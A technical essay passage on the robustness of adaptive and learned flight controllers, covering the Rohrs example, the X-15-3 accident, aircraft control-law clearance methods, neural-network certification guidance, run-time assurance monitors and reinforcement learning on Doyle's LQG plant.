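Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when those assumptions fail. Their plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The first factor is the nominal plant above. The second has poles at −15 ± 2j. It is heavily damped and about fifteen times faster than the first, so a designer could reasonably leave it out. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), the adaptation rate is 1, and the gains start at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65.

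With constant gains, the closed-loop poles would be the roots of s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y, and the loop would be stable for every k_y between −17 and 0.5. A fixed controller with k_y = −1 could therefore tolerate a 17-fold increase in gain. If k_y falls below −17, the loop starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output lags its input by 180 degrees.

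The drift is easiest to follow with a command of zero and a constant error of 3 in the measured output. For any given k_y the measurement settles at 3/(1 − 2k_y). The reference model's output is zero, so the tracking error has the same value and

k̇_y = −9/(1 − 2k_y)².

This rate is always negative because stronger feedback shrinks the error but never removes it. By this formula, k_y passes −17 after about 800 seconds. In the published simulation, which covers about 1,100 seconds, the output stayed settled for a long time before the loop became unstable.

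A sinusoidal disturbance has the same effect. It appears in both the measured output and the tracking error, and the adaptation rule multiplies the two. The product contains the square of a sine wave, whose average is positive, so k_y drifts downwards. With r = 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but k_y continued to drift and the loop became unstable within 560 seconds. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving the disturbance therefore quadruples that time but does not prevent the failure.

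When Rohrs and colleagues raised the frequency to 16.1 radians per second, the loop failed within 72 seconds. The plant inverts a sine wave at that frequency, so gain changes meant to reduce the error increase it instead. The loop can also fail without a disturbance if the command contains that frequency. With r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, it became unstable within 20 seconds, even though its gains would have been well inside the stable range if held constant. With r = 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, it remained stable in a run of the same length.

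The size of the danger was in dispute at first. An earlier version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in a report with the same title as the 1985 article, thanked two colleagues for pointing out errors in those simulations and published corrected ones. The disturbances in the corrected runs were far from tiny, but the drift still occurred, and the report still concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious alternatives to other methods. The 1985 article accepted such algorithms where a proven backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability.

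### Repairs to the adaptation rule

In a commentary that the journal printed after the 1985 article, Karl Johan Åström argued that the trouble came from adjusting two gains with a command that could determine only one. With a constant command, every pair of gains for which k_r + k_y = 0.5 gives the nominal plant the correct steady output. The gains can therefore move along this line without changing that output, and the disturbance pushes them along it.

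Åström's remedy was persistent excitation, a command that varies enough to determine every gain. For two gains, a single sine wave is sufficient if it is slow enough to avoid exciting the fast dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbance. The drawback is that the plant has to keep moving when its operator may want it to hold still. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that such a loop may tolerate only extremely small model errors and disturbances. Åström's alternative, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", was to monitor the excitation and switch adaptation off when it was poor.

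Other repairs change the adaptation rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains the drift as a form of wind-up, in which an integrator keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the tracking error is below a chosen threshold. In the example with the constant measurement error of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop k_y at −2.5. The threshold has to exceed the error that the disturbance leaves behind, so the designer needs a bound on the disturbance. The controller also never corrects tracking errors below the threshold.

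Leakage, also called sigma-modification, adds a term that constantly pulls each gain back towards zero or towards a prior guess:

k̇_y = −γye − σk_y.

With σ = 0.01 and γ = 1, k_y in the same example would settle near −5.8, well short of instability. But leakage also acts when there is no disturbance. Under a constant command of 2, it would slowly move both gains along Åström's line to about 0.25. The output would still be almost exactly right, but the loop would respond to the next change of command with a time constant of 2 seconds, compared with a third of a second for the reference model. The controller would have lost the gains it had found earlier and would have to adapt again.

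Projection keeps the gains within a range that the designer chooses in advance. If the lower limit on k_y is −10, the disturbance pushes it to −10 and no further, and the loop then has an upper gain margin of 1.7. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that, for a class of fast dynamics that includes Rohrs's, projection keeps all signals bounded under any command. Most earlier replies to the example had been qualitative or had held only near one operating condition. But bounded signals can still track the command badly, and a gain may stay at its limit for as long as a disturbance lasts. Choosing a range that excludes dangerous gains and contains good ones also requires some of the knowledge of the plant that adaptation was meant to make unnecessary.

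Dead zones and leakage mainly prevent drift caused by bounded disturbances. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes unmodelled dynamics as a much harder problem. *Model Reference Adaptive Control with Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2021) presents a discrete-time design that achieves more than boundedness. Its errors decay exponentially, noise has a bounded effect, and the loop provably tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and some change in the plant over time.

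### The MH-96 and the loss of X-15-3

Honeywell built its MH-96 adaptive controller well before this theory existed. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Three were built, and only X-15-3 carried the MH-96. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the controller compared the aircraft's measured rates of pitch, roll and yaw with the rates it should have had, multiplied each difference by a variable gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.

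An onboard gain computer adjusted those gains during flight. In the reconstruction by Dydek and colleagues, it filtered the controller's output to isolate oscillations near 0.5 hertz, where the designers expected instability to appear. It lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. The threshold and the frequency band stayed fixed. In effect, the computer kept the gain as high as it could without visible oscillation, rather than minimising tracking error directly. The MH-96 therefore operated close to the edge of stability by design, with an upper gain margin near 1.

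Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. Engineers could also design and install the MH-96 quickly because they did not have to work out gains for each flight condition in advance.

Major Michael Adams died flying the X-15 on 15 November 1967. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded the controls, and he switched to backups. He then rocked the wings as planned, but further than intended, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the aircraft pointed 15° to the right of its flight path. The heading drifted again during the descent until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

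Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then upside down in a steep dive. The MH-96 began a sustained oscillation, called a limit cycle, that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

The controller's best-documented contribution to the accident came after the spin, when the limit cycle kept the aircraft in its dive. It does not by itself explain the heading error that led to the spin. The Air Force–NASA accident board attributed that error mainly to the pilot. The board judged that Adams confused the roll and yaw indications and yawed the aircraft to 90° or more, possibly because of a misread display, distraction or vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the investigation also found that technical problems had greatly increased his workload.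 The board recommended a heading indicator in the control room because nobody on the ground had been able to see the heading drift.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the controller and aircraft together could have caused the crash. Their simulation, described in a 2008 conference paper, combined a six-degree-of-freedom model of the aircraft with a model of its MH-96 controller. It represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand combined pitch and roll surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15°, left its planned path near the peak, spun and developed a limit cycle. In the simulation, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

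This shows that a sudden actuator fault could have produced much of the observed sequence without pilot error. It is weaker evidence that such a fault occurred, because Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings, reconstructed the events mainly from the radio transcript, and assumed the 80 per cent loss. They modelled the pilot as an ordinary feedback controller for speed and altitude, so the simulation could not include disorientation. The conference paper also claims that all 200 flights would have been safe with a modern adaptive controller. That controller did complete the simulated manoeuvre after the same fault, but its designers had built it to handle this kind of loss of effectiveness, along with actuator limits, so the test is little evidence of how it would handle other faults.

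NASA re-examined the accident in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), which studied how failures in the aircraft's systems, the adaptive controller and the people involved affected one another. In 2014 this was still the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Margins for a loop whose gains change

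Gain and phase margins are calculated from a frequency response L(jω), which exists because a linear loop with constant gains always changes a sine wave of a given frequency in the same way. An adaptive loop has no such fixed response, because its behaviour also depends on the size of the sine wave, the command and everything that has already changed the gains. An engineer can freeze the gains at one instant and calculate margins for the frozen loop, but Rohrs's loop became unstable under a 16.1 radian-per-second command even though its frozen versions were comfortably stable. Multiplying the plant's gain by a test factor doesn't give a reliable margin either, because the controller starts adapting to the change during the test.

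The delay margin is still meaningful, because testers can lengthen a delay in a running adaptive loop until the signals grow without limit. The measured margin can vary greatly with the commands, disturbances and starting gains in the test.

The nominal plant from the Rohrs example is simple enough to show this by calculation. Suppose the gains have reached 1.5 and −1 and the command is constant. For small deviations, the adaptation then behaves like an ordinary integral term of strength 2γr², and the loop is

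2/(s + 1) × (1 + 2γr²/s).

The delay margin follows from the usual formula.

| Adaptation rate γ | Constant command r | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed gains) | any | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 seconds |
| 1 | 4 | 0.046 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 0.019 seconds |

Faster adaptation removes tracking errors sooner but reduces the delay the system can tolerate almost in proportion. Doubling the command r cuts this delay margin to about a quarter, even with the same plant and adaptation rule. A tester who measured the margin only at r = 2 would considerably overestimate it for r = 4.

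In later work on adaptive flight control, NASA researchers tried to preserve the delay margin as well as tracking. They compared a standard adaptation rule with a modified one in simulations of a damaged transport aircraft. With the modified rule, the aircraft followed the reference model and kept a sufficient delay margin. Pavlock, Larson and Less report in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that NASA also flight-tested adaptive control on a full-scale F-18.

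According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finding usable stability margins for adaptive systems had been an open problem since the early 1980s. The thesis proves such margins for a class of linear plants. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues explain that the main step is to treat the loop as linear when projection holds a gain at its limit, so that the tools for linear loops apply there. Their proof requires measurements of the plant's full state, as do the guaranteed margins of the LQR.

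## How aircraft control laws are tested before flight

Clearance is the work of showing that an aircraft's controller, or control law, is safe to fly. The usual procedure assumes that every gain is constant or follows a fixed schedule of speed and height, so engineers know in advance which gains will apply in which conditions. The adaptive controller of X-15-3 did not meet that assumption, but most modern control laws do. Their clearance starts with linear calculations, then moves to simulation and finally to flight.

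### Flight conditions and required margins

Engineers start from a detailed nonlinear simulation of the aircraft. They pick a speed, a height and a loading, and find the control settings that hold the aircraft in steady flight there. Then they replace the equations of motion with linear ones that are accurate for small deviations from that steady state. Even a grid of twelve speeds, ten heights and eight combinations of fuel and payload gives 960 linear models, each of which needs its own margin calculation. Engineers calculate margins only at these points and assume that nothing worse happens between them. A finer grid makes this assumption safer but cannot prove it.

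The best-known numerical requirements come from the US Air Force specification MIL-F-9490D of 1975. It sets margins for each oscillation, or mode, according to the mode's frequency and the airspeed. Each margin applies in both directions.

| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | At the limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first bending mode of the airframe | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
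| Above the first bending mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

The usual margins of 6 dB in gain and 45° in phase apply to the middle frequency band, which contains most of the motion a pilot controls. Bending modes need larger margins because engineers know the airframe's response less well at high frequencies. The margins have to hold for the least favourable balance, mass distribution and external load. At 15 per cent above the limit airspeed, the loop only has to be stable at its nominal gain and phase.

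The 6 dB and 45° margins lie in the range that earlier successful aircraft had used, and nobody derived them from a theory of how wrong a model can be. A manufacturer could propose its own margins, based on expected modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and maintenance mistakes, but they had to be at least half the standard ones. The successor document, the Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), closed the specification to new designs and referred designers to the industry standard SAE AS94900, which keeps the same margins.

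### What the civil rules require

Junnarkar and colleagues write that gain and phase margins are accepted "to the point of being a part of regulations" of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. They cite Part 25, the airworthiness rules for transport aircraft, without naming a section.

The most relevant section is 25.629, on aeroelastic stability, which covers flutter and other interactions between the airflow and a flexible airframe. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, it requires "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to the design dive speed, and no instability up to 15 per cent beyond it. It gives no figure for gain or phase. Section 25.672, on systems that artificially stabilise an aircraft, first requires that the pilot receive a clear warning if such a system fails dangerously, according to the FAA's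 *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022). For small aeroplanes, the rule in the eCFR's *Stability* requires particular motions to be stable, such as the coupled yawing and rolling known as Dutch roll.

The FAA's guidance document *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends at least 6 dB of gain margin and, separately, 60° of phase margin for the structural modes, in any single feedback loop, at speeds up to the design dive speed. Junnarkar and colleagues are therefore right about how the FAA judges feedback loops. But the guidance describes one way of complying with the rule and has no force of law. A manufacturer may justify other criteria, so missing the 6 dB margin would not automatically break the rule.

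### Several uncertainties at once

Both the military specification and the FAA guidance vary one loop at a time. Lehtomaki and colleagues objected to this practice with a plant that has two axes:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁ + bu₂,
ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₂.

The controller is u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Both closed-loop poles are at −2 for any b, and each loop stays stable under any increase in gain. Let b = 100, and suppose the first control also has a slight effect ε on the second axis that the model omits. The second equation becomes ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₂ + εu₁, and the poles move to −2 ± √(100ε). The aircraft is unstable when ε exceeds 0.04, and no single-loop test on the nominal model reveals this instability.

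Lehtomaki and colleagues proposed a test based on the matrix I + G(jω), where G is the response round all the loops together. Its smallest singular value is a matrix version of the distance to −1. If that value never falls below some a less than 1, the gains of all loops can change at once by any factors between 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 − a). For b = 100, a is about 0.035, so the test guarantees stability for gain changes of only 3 or 4 per cent. This plant is stable for every pair of positive gains, so the guarantee is far too pessimistic. It is so narrow because the test also allows for cross-effects as large as the gain errors, whether or not the aircraft could have them. The guarantee also depends on the units used. If engineers measure the first axis in units ten times larger, the guaranteed range for the same aircraft becomes about 0.75 to 1.49.

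The structured singular value, written μ, removes both defects. Doyle introduced it in 1982. Engineers write every uncertain quantity as its nominal value plus its range multiplied by an unknown δ between −1 and 1, and collect the unknowns on the diagonal of a matrix Δ. Everything else in the loop, seen from those unknowns, forms a matrix M(jω). Then

μ(M) = 1 / (the size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

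where the size of Δ is its largest |δ|, and the determinant reaches zero when the loop is on the edge of instability. If μ stays below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every combination of values within the stated ranges. The disk margin for several channels, which exposed the spinning satellite, is a μ calculation with complex unknowns.

For the two-axis plant, b = 100(1 + 0.4δ₁) and ε = 0.03δ₂, so b may be off by up to 40 per cent and ε by up to 0.03. The loop is unstable when bε exceeds 4. Varying b alone never causes this, because the nominal ε is zero. Varying ε alone raises bε to at most 100 × 0.03 = 3, which could grow by a third before reaching the limit. Varying both can raise it to 140 × 0.03 = 4.2. The smallest destabilising combination has δ₁ and δ₂ both equal to 0.96, so μ peaks at 1/0.96 = 1.04 and the design fails clearance. If better wind-tunnel data narrow the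 uncertainty in b to 30 per cent, the peak falls to 0.98 and the same controller passes.

With dozens of uncertain parameters, an exact calculation can take impractically long, so programs calculate an upper and a lower bound instead. An upper bound below 1 proves that the loop is stable across the parameter ranges. A lower bound above 1 comes with a specific combination of parameter values that makes the loop unstable. If 1 lies between the bounds, the result is inconclusive. The proof applies only to constant parameters, so parameters that change while the aircraft manoeuvres need a different analysis.

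### Simulated flights and what a clean record proves

The nonlinear simulation includes what the linear models omit, such as gusts, computing delays, sensor noise, actuator limits and failures in flight. The failures that manufacturers have to examine under the FAA guidance include unbalanced fuel, ice, a broken engine support and stopped engines. Where stability depends on the stiffness or damping of the control system, they also have to assume that two hydraulic systems or two electrical systems fail together, however unlikely they calculate this to be.

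Engineers often run thousands of simulated flights under randomly drawn conditions, a method called Monte Carlo. If each flight independently fails with probability p, the chance that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So if n flights all succeed, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3 per cent for a thousand flights.

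The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the flights. In the two-axis example with b uncertain by 40 per cent, about one combination in 1,000 is unstable if both unknowns are spread evenly over their ranges. For the same aircraft, fewer than one draw in 7,000 fails if the tester instead uses bell curves that reach the ends of those ranges at three standard deviations.

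Sampling also cannot confirm failure rates as low as those used in civil aviation. The FAA guidance treats a combination of failures as extremely improbable if it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure with the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without the event. Manufacturers instead combine the measured failure rates of components, which requires assumptions about how independent the components are.

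### Tests on the ground and in the air

Some instabilities appear only when the real equipment is in the aircraft. When engineers first installed a new autopilot steering system in a B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate on the ground at 4.2 hertz, and the swings grew until an automatic switch disconnected the system. The feedback loop ran through the column and involved no airflow. The engineers stopped the oscillation by changing a filter and moving the sensor that measured the pilot's force.

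In flight, engineers can measure the loop without opening it. They add a small sine wave to the signal going to an actuator and raise its frequency slowly, which they call a frequency sweep. If V is the total signal that enters the actuator and C is the part that the controller sends back, then

L(jω) = −C(jω)/V(jω).

If, at some frequency, the returned wave is in step with the total signal and half as large, then L = −0.5 and the loop can tolerate a doubling of its gain. Test crews compare the result with the prediction before they fly faster. For new transport designs, section 25.629 also requires full-scale flight flutter tests up to the highest demonstrated speed.

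Flight tests do not measure every stability margin. If a crew raises the gain until an oscillation starts, the slower mode usually becomes unstable first, which hides the limit for the faster modes. Engineers therefore rely largely on calculation to show compliance at high frequencies. A frequency sweep also has to be small enough to be safe, so it never pushes an actuator to its limits.

### The Gripen accidents

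The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is unstable in pitch without its control law. The first prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on its sixth flight, after growing pitch oscillations that the pilot's corrections helped to sustain. Saab revised the control law, and Gripen flights resumed. In August 1993 a production Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. Its pilot, who had also flown the prototype in 1989, made large, rapid stick movements at low speed. The control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement, the aircraft responded late, and his corrections made the oscillation worse. He ejected and survived.

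A limit on how fast a control surface can move reduces the phase margin by adding lag. If a controller demands a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, the demanded rate peaks at Aω. When this peak exceeds about 1.9 times the surface's maximum rate R, the surface moves back and forth at constant speed R and reverses only when the returning demand matches its position. The surface then lags the demand by arccos(πR/(2Aω)).

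A control surface that can move at up to 60 degrees per second can exactly follow a demand at one cycle per second up to an amplitude of 9.5°. At an amplitude of 21°, it has a phase lag of 45°, which uses up the entire phase margin required by the military specification. It also delivers only 57 per cent of the demanded motion, which is dangerous for an aircraft that needs a minimum gain to stay stable. A linear calculation or a small-amplitude frequency sweep would not reveal this problem, because the loop keeps its full margins at small amplitudes.

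The pilot makes matters worse because he acts as a second controller around the first. When the aircraft responds late, he moves the stick harder, which increases both the amplitude and the lag. The margins that engineers calculate with the stick held still do not include this loop. The accident investigation found that Saab and its customer had known that large, fast stick movements could cause these oscillations, but had judged such movements too unlikely to matter. Saab later added a correction to the rate limiters that makes the control surface reverse as soon as the demand does, which removes much of the lag.

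MIL-F-9490D required manufacturers to include major nonlinearities in their stability analyses, and actuator rate limits were a well-known example. Including them complicates the analysis because the result then depends on the amplitude, and someone has to choose which amplitudes to test.

Nonlinearity can also limit an instability. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 747-8F describe an oscillation of the airframe that starts by itself and never quite dies out. The mode is linearly unstable, but nonlinearities in the aircraft stop it from growing without limit. Boeing proposed a control function that moves the outboard ailerons to reduce the oscillation but not eliminate it. The FAA still classed the motion as an aeroelastic instability, which section 25.629 forbids, so it wrote conditions specifically for that aircraft.

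### When the control law is a neural network

Engineers can put a neural network through most of these steps. They can differentiate it at each steady flight condition to get local gains, then calculate stability margins from them. They can also run the network in the simulator and do frequency sweeps of the loop in flight. However, each result covers only a limited range of conditions.

A conventional scheduled control law changes its gains slowly with speed and height, so one linear model also represents nearby flight conditions. Many neural networks consist of units that switch on or off at a threshold, which makes the network exactly linear within each region of its input space, with different gains in different regions. One layer of 100 units with ten inputs can divide that space into as many as 19 trillion regions. Most regions may have similar gains, but the stability margin at the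 steady flight condition guarantees nothing about the region that a gust moves the aircraft into. Researchers have proved margins that cover all the regions together, but only for small networks controlling simple systems.

Neural networks also complicate software approval, where established practice requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement and exercise it in tests. A few runs exercise all of a network's code, which is a short routine of multiplications and additions. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight implements a checkable requirement.

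The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most developed guidance on machine learning in aviation. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. Developers should define the operational design domain, the full set of conditions in which the network may run. They should then show that the training and test data represent that domain, that the network performs adequately on data it has not seen, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a collection of data, but leaves reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems for later.

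Concept papers are not binding, but in November 2025 EASA took a first step towards formal rules by publishing a notice of proposed amendment, open for comment until February 2026. The notice contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them, and links them to the European Union's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general text to particular fields of aviation.

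The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft describes how developers should specify, train, verify and install a machine-learning component so that a regulator can approve it. The planned first edition will cover only supervised learning with weights that stay frozen in service. A control law trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside both this edition and the concept paper. Neither document sets a numerical requirement for neural networks to replace the 6 dB and 45° requirements.

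### Surrounding an unverified policy

In run-time assurance, the network controls the aircraft while a simpler program, the monitor, checks the aircraft's state. If the monitor predicts that the aircraft is about to leave a safe region, it switches control to a conventional fallback controller. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, not the network. The idea goes back at least to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which let operators try new control software on a running system.

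The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. In Doyle's 1978 plant, the second state follows ẋ₂ = x₂ + u. If |u| ≤ 1 and there is no noise, this state cannot be brought back to zero once x₂ reaches 1. If the monitor checks every T seconds and the network may apply the worst input, u = 1, between checks, a state at a can reach (a + 1)eᵀ − 1 by the next check. The monitor must therefore switch whenever x₂ exceeds 2e⁻ᵀ − 1, which is 0.81 for T = 0.1 and 0.48 for T = 0.3. No positive threshold works if T exceeds 0.69.

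Model error also affects this calculation. If the real actuator can deliver only 0.9 in either direction, the point of no return moves down to 0.9. A state just below the old threshold of 0.81 can reach 0.99 before the next check, so a monitor designed for the nominal plant would intervene too late.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies in simulation with a monitor that could hand control to an LQR controller. The policies chose both an action and how long to hold it before measuring the plant's state again, and were rewarded for long intervals. At each decision, the monitor used the linearised nominal plant to predict the value of a critical angle at the end of the interval. If the prediction crossed a threshold, the LQR controller took over at the shortest interval. The threshold was set below the angle at which the LQR controller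 would reach its actuator limit.

The plants were a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a quadrotor drone confined to a vertical plane and a quadrotor in three dimensions with 12 state variables. For the first three, Haroon and colleagues proved that the fallback never increases V = xᵀPx, a quadratic measure of the distance from equilibrium. The proof applies to the linearised nominal plant while the actuators are not saturated. It does not guarantee that the critical angle stays below the threshold, because the angle can grow while V shrinks.

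They then changed the mass by up to 30 per cent in either direction and kept the LQR gains and the monitor's threshold at their nominal values. With a mass 30 per cent too low, the policy for the pole on a cart shortened its average interval by 37 per cent to 0.20 seconds, and the monitor intervened in 13.9 per cent of decisions, but the system stayed stable. At this mass, a conventional method that picks the longest interval that is safe according to its nominal model failed on both the pendulum and the cart. Under constant, periodic and sudden disturbances, the monitor intervened more often as the disturbances grew, and every run finished safely.

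The override appears to matter, because violations on the planar quadrotor reached 35 per cent when Haroon and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for crossing the predicted limit but no override. With the override, however, the pendulum's deviation, accumulated over a run, was more than 20 times as large as under an LQR controller that acted at the shortest interval. Their standard evaluation used 100 runs per policy. Even if all 100 were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent by the 3/n rule.

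The three-dimensional quadrotor gives much weaker evidence for run-time assurance, although its results look the best. The monitor never intervened, even when the mass was off by up to 30 per cent or thrust disturbances were added. But it checks the drone's tilt, while the thrust disturbances mainly change its height. An intervention would also not have steadied the drone, because the fallback controller was unstable on its own nominal model at the chosen update interval of 0.04 seconds, with some deviations growing by 19 per cent at each update. Haroon and colleagues kept this setting to see how the learned policy would behave where their proof does not apply.

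## Reinforcement learning on the 1978 example

To derive Doyle's LQG controller from its two Riccati equations, a designer needs the plant's equations, whereas a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs only trials. But the LQG problem is a special case of reinforcement learning, and a learner that solves it perfectly on Doyle's plant ends up with the same controller. Learning from trials therefore gives no extra protection against model errors on this plant.

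### The LQG problem as a learning problem

A partially observable Markov decision process is a task in which the policy receives noisy or incomplete observations of the state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the policy's action.

With a sampling computer, the LQG problem has exactly this form. The next state is Ax_t + Bu_t plus Gaussian noise, the observation is Cx_t plus Gaussian noise, and the reward at each step is

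r_t = −(x_tᵀQx_t + u_tᵀRu_t),

where Q and R weight state errors and control effort. Maximising the average reward is the same as minimising the LQG cost. A learner that succeeds completely therefore finds the LQG controller, whichever algorithm it uses, and the controller's margins do not depend on how anyone found it.

### Three million gradient steps on Doyle's plant

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1000 and a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds. Their policy calculated each action from the two previous actions and the two previous measurements:

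u_{t+1} = θ₂u_t + θ₁u_{t−1} + θ₃y_t + (θ₄ − θ₂θ₃)y_{t−1}.

The rule has four adjustable coefficients and contains no plant equations. One setting of the coefficients gives the optimal LQG controller, so the search could in principle find it.

The learning algorithm started from random coefficients and improved them with 100 gradient steps. It repeated this from 30,000 random starts and kept the best policy. A normal learner would estimate the expected reward and its gradient by averaging many simulated runs. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated both exactly from the plant's equations, which removed all sampling noise. The experiment therefore shows what policy an ideal learner would reach, but not how many trials a real one would need.

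| | Optimal LQG controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Stable range of gain factors | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |
| Disk margin as a gain factor, m_d | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

The learned policy's cost is 8.3 per cent higher than the optimal controller's, and the policy is almost as fragile. An actuator 1.1 per cent stronger than the simulated one makes the loop unstable. This happens because the policy multiplies the latest measurement by −20.3 and the one before it by 21.4, so the two terms nearly cancel for a slowly changing signal. This leaves a loop gain of about −0.99 at zero frequency, very close to the critical point −1.

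The policy is slightly more robust than the LQG controller only because the search stopped short of the optimum. A longer search would have lowered the cost by up to 8 per cent and shrunk the tolerance for a strong actuator from 1.1 per cent towards 0.07 per cent. The reward would have improved steadily during training. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that such a policy could fail when it moves from the simulator to a real machine, when that machine wears, or when a manufacturer copies the policy to other machines of the same type.

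Some work on "robust" reinforcement learning concerns the robustness of the learning process rather than of the learned controller. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Pang and Jiang, 2021) proves that a standard algorithm for the LQR problem still ends close to the optimal controller if the error in each learning step is small. If the optimal controller is itself fragile, this robustness only helps the learner reach it more reliably.

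### When the policy class excludes the optimum

Venkataraman and Seiler's second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft, tests whether the four-coefficient policy was fragile only because its family contained the LQG controller. The plant has a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped bending motion at 10. Its optimal LQG controller has four internal states, a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin m_d of 1.0091. The learned policies had only three internal states, so none could reproduce the LQG controller.

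In 25 training trials, each with 10,000 random starts, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085. Their disk margins m_d ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. The least robust were about as fragile as the LQG controller, and even the most robust guaranteed stability only for gain changes of up to about 31 per cent, well short of the usual factor of two. A simpler policy can thus be more robust by luck, but the reward did not favour robust policies. The costs differed by only about 13 per cent from lowest to highest, so a low cost was also a poor guide to the margin.

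### More noise or a varying actuator

Training under harsher disturbances, an obvious remedy, may make the problem worse. Doyle noted that stronger driving noise shrinks the stability margins for his plant, because the optimal filter responds more strongly to each measurement. In his continuous-time version, raising the disturbance intensity from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the tolerance for an actuator stronger than modelled from 0.09 to 0.009 per cent.

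Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the policy's action by 1 + δ during training, drawing δ at random between −b and b. This is a simple case of domain randomisation. The random factor acts inside the feedback loop, as a real model error does. If a policy is unstable for some of the drawn factors, its errors keep growing in those trials and greatly lower its average reward.

A plant with one state shows the difference in a few lines. Suppose

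x_{t+1} = 2x_t + mu_t + w_t and u_t = −kx_t,

where m is the actuator's strength, w_t is noise with variance W, and the cost is the long-run average of u². For a stable loop, the cost is

Wk²/(1 − (2 − mk)²).

On the nominal plant, with m = 1, the best gain is k = 1.5. Increasing W multiplies the cost of every k by the same factor, so stronger noise does not change the best gain. The loop with k = 1.5 is stable for m between 0.67 and 2.

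If m instead varies uniformly between 0.6 and 1.4 in training, the gain of 1.5 fails with the weakest actuators, so its expected cost is infinite. The best gain becomes 1.83, which keeps the loop stable from m = 0.55 to m = 1.64. On the nominal plant, the cost with this gain is 15 per cent above the optimum.

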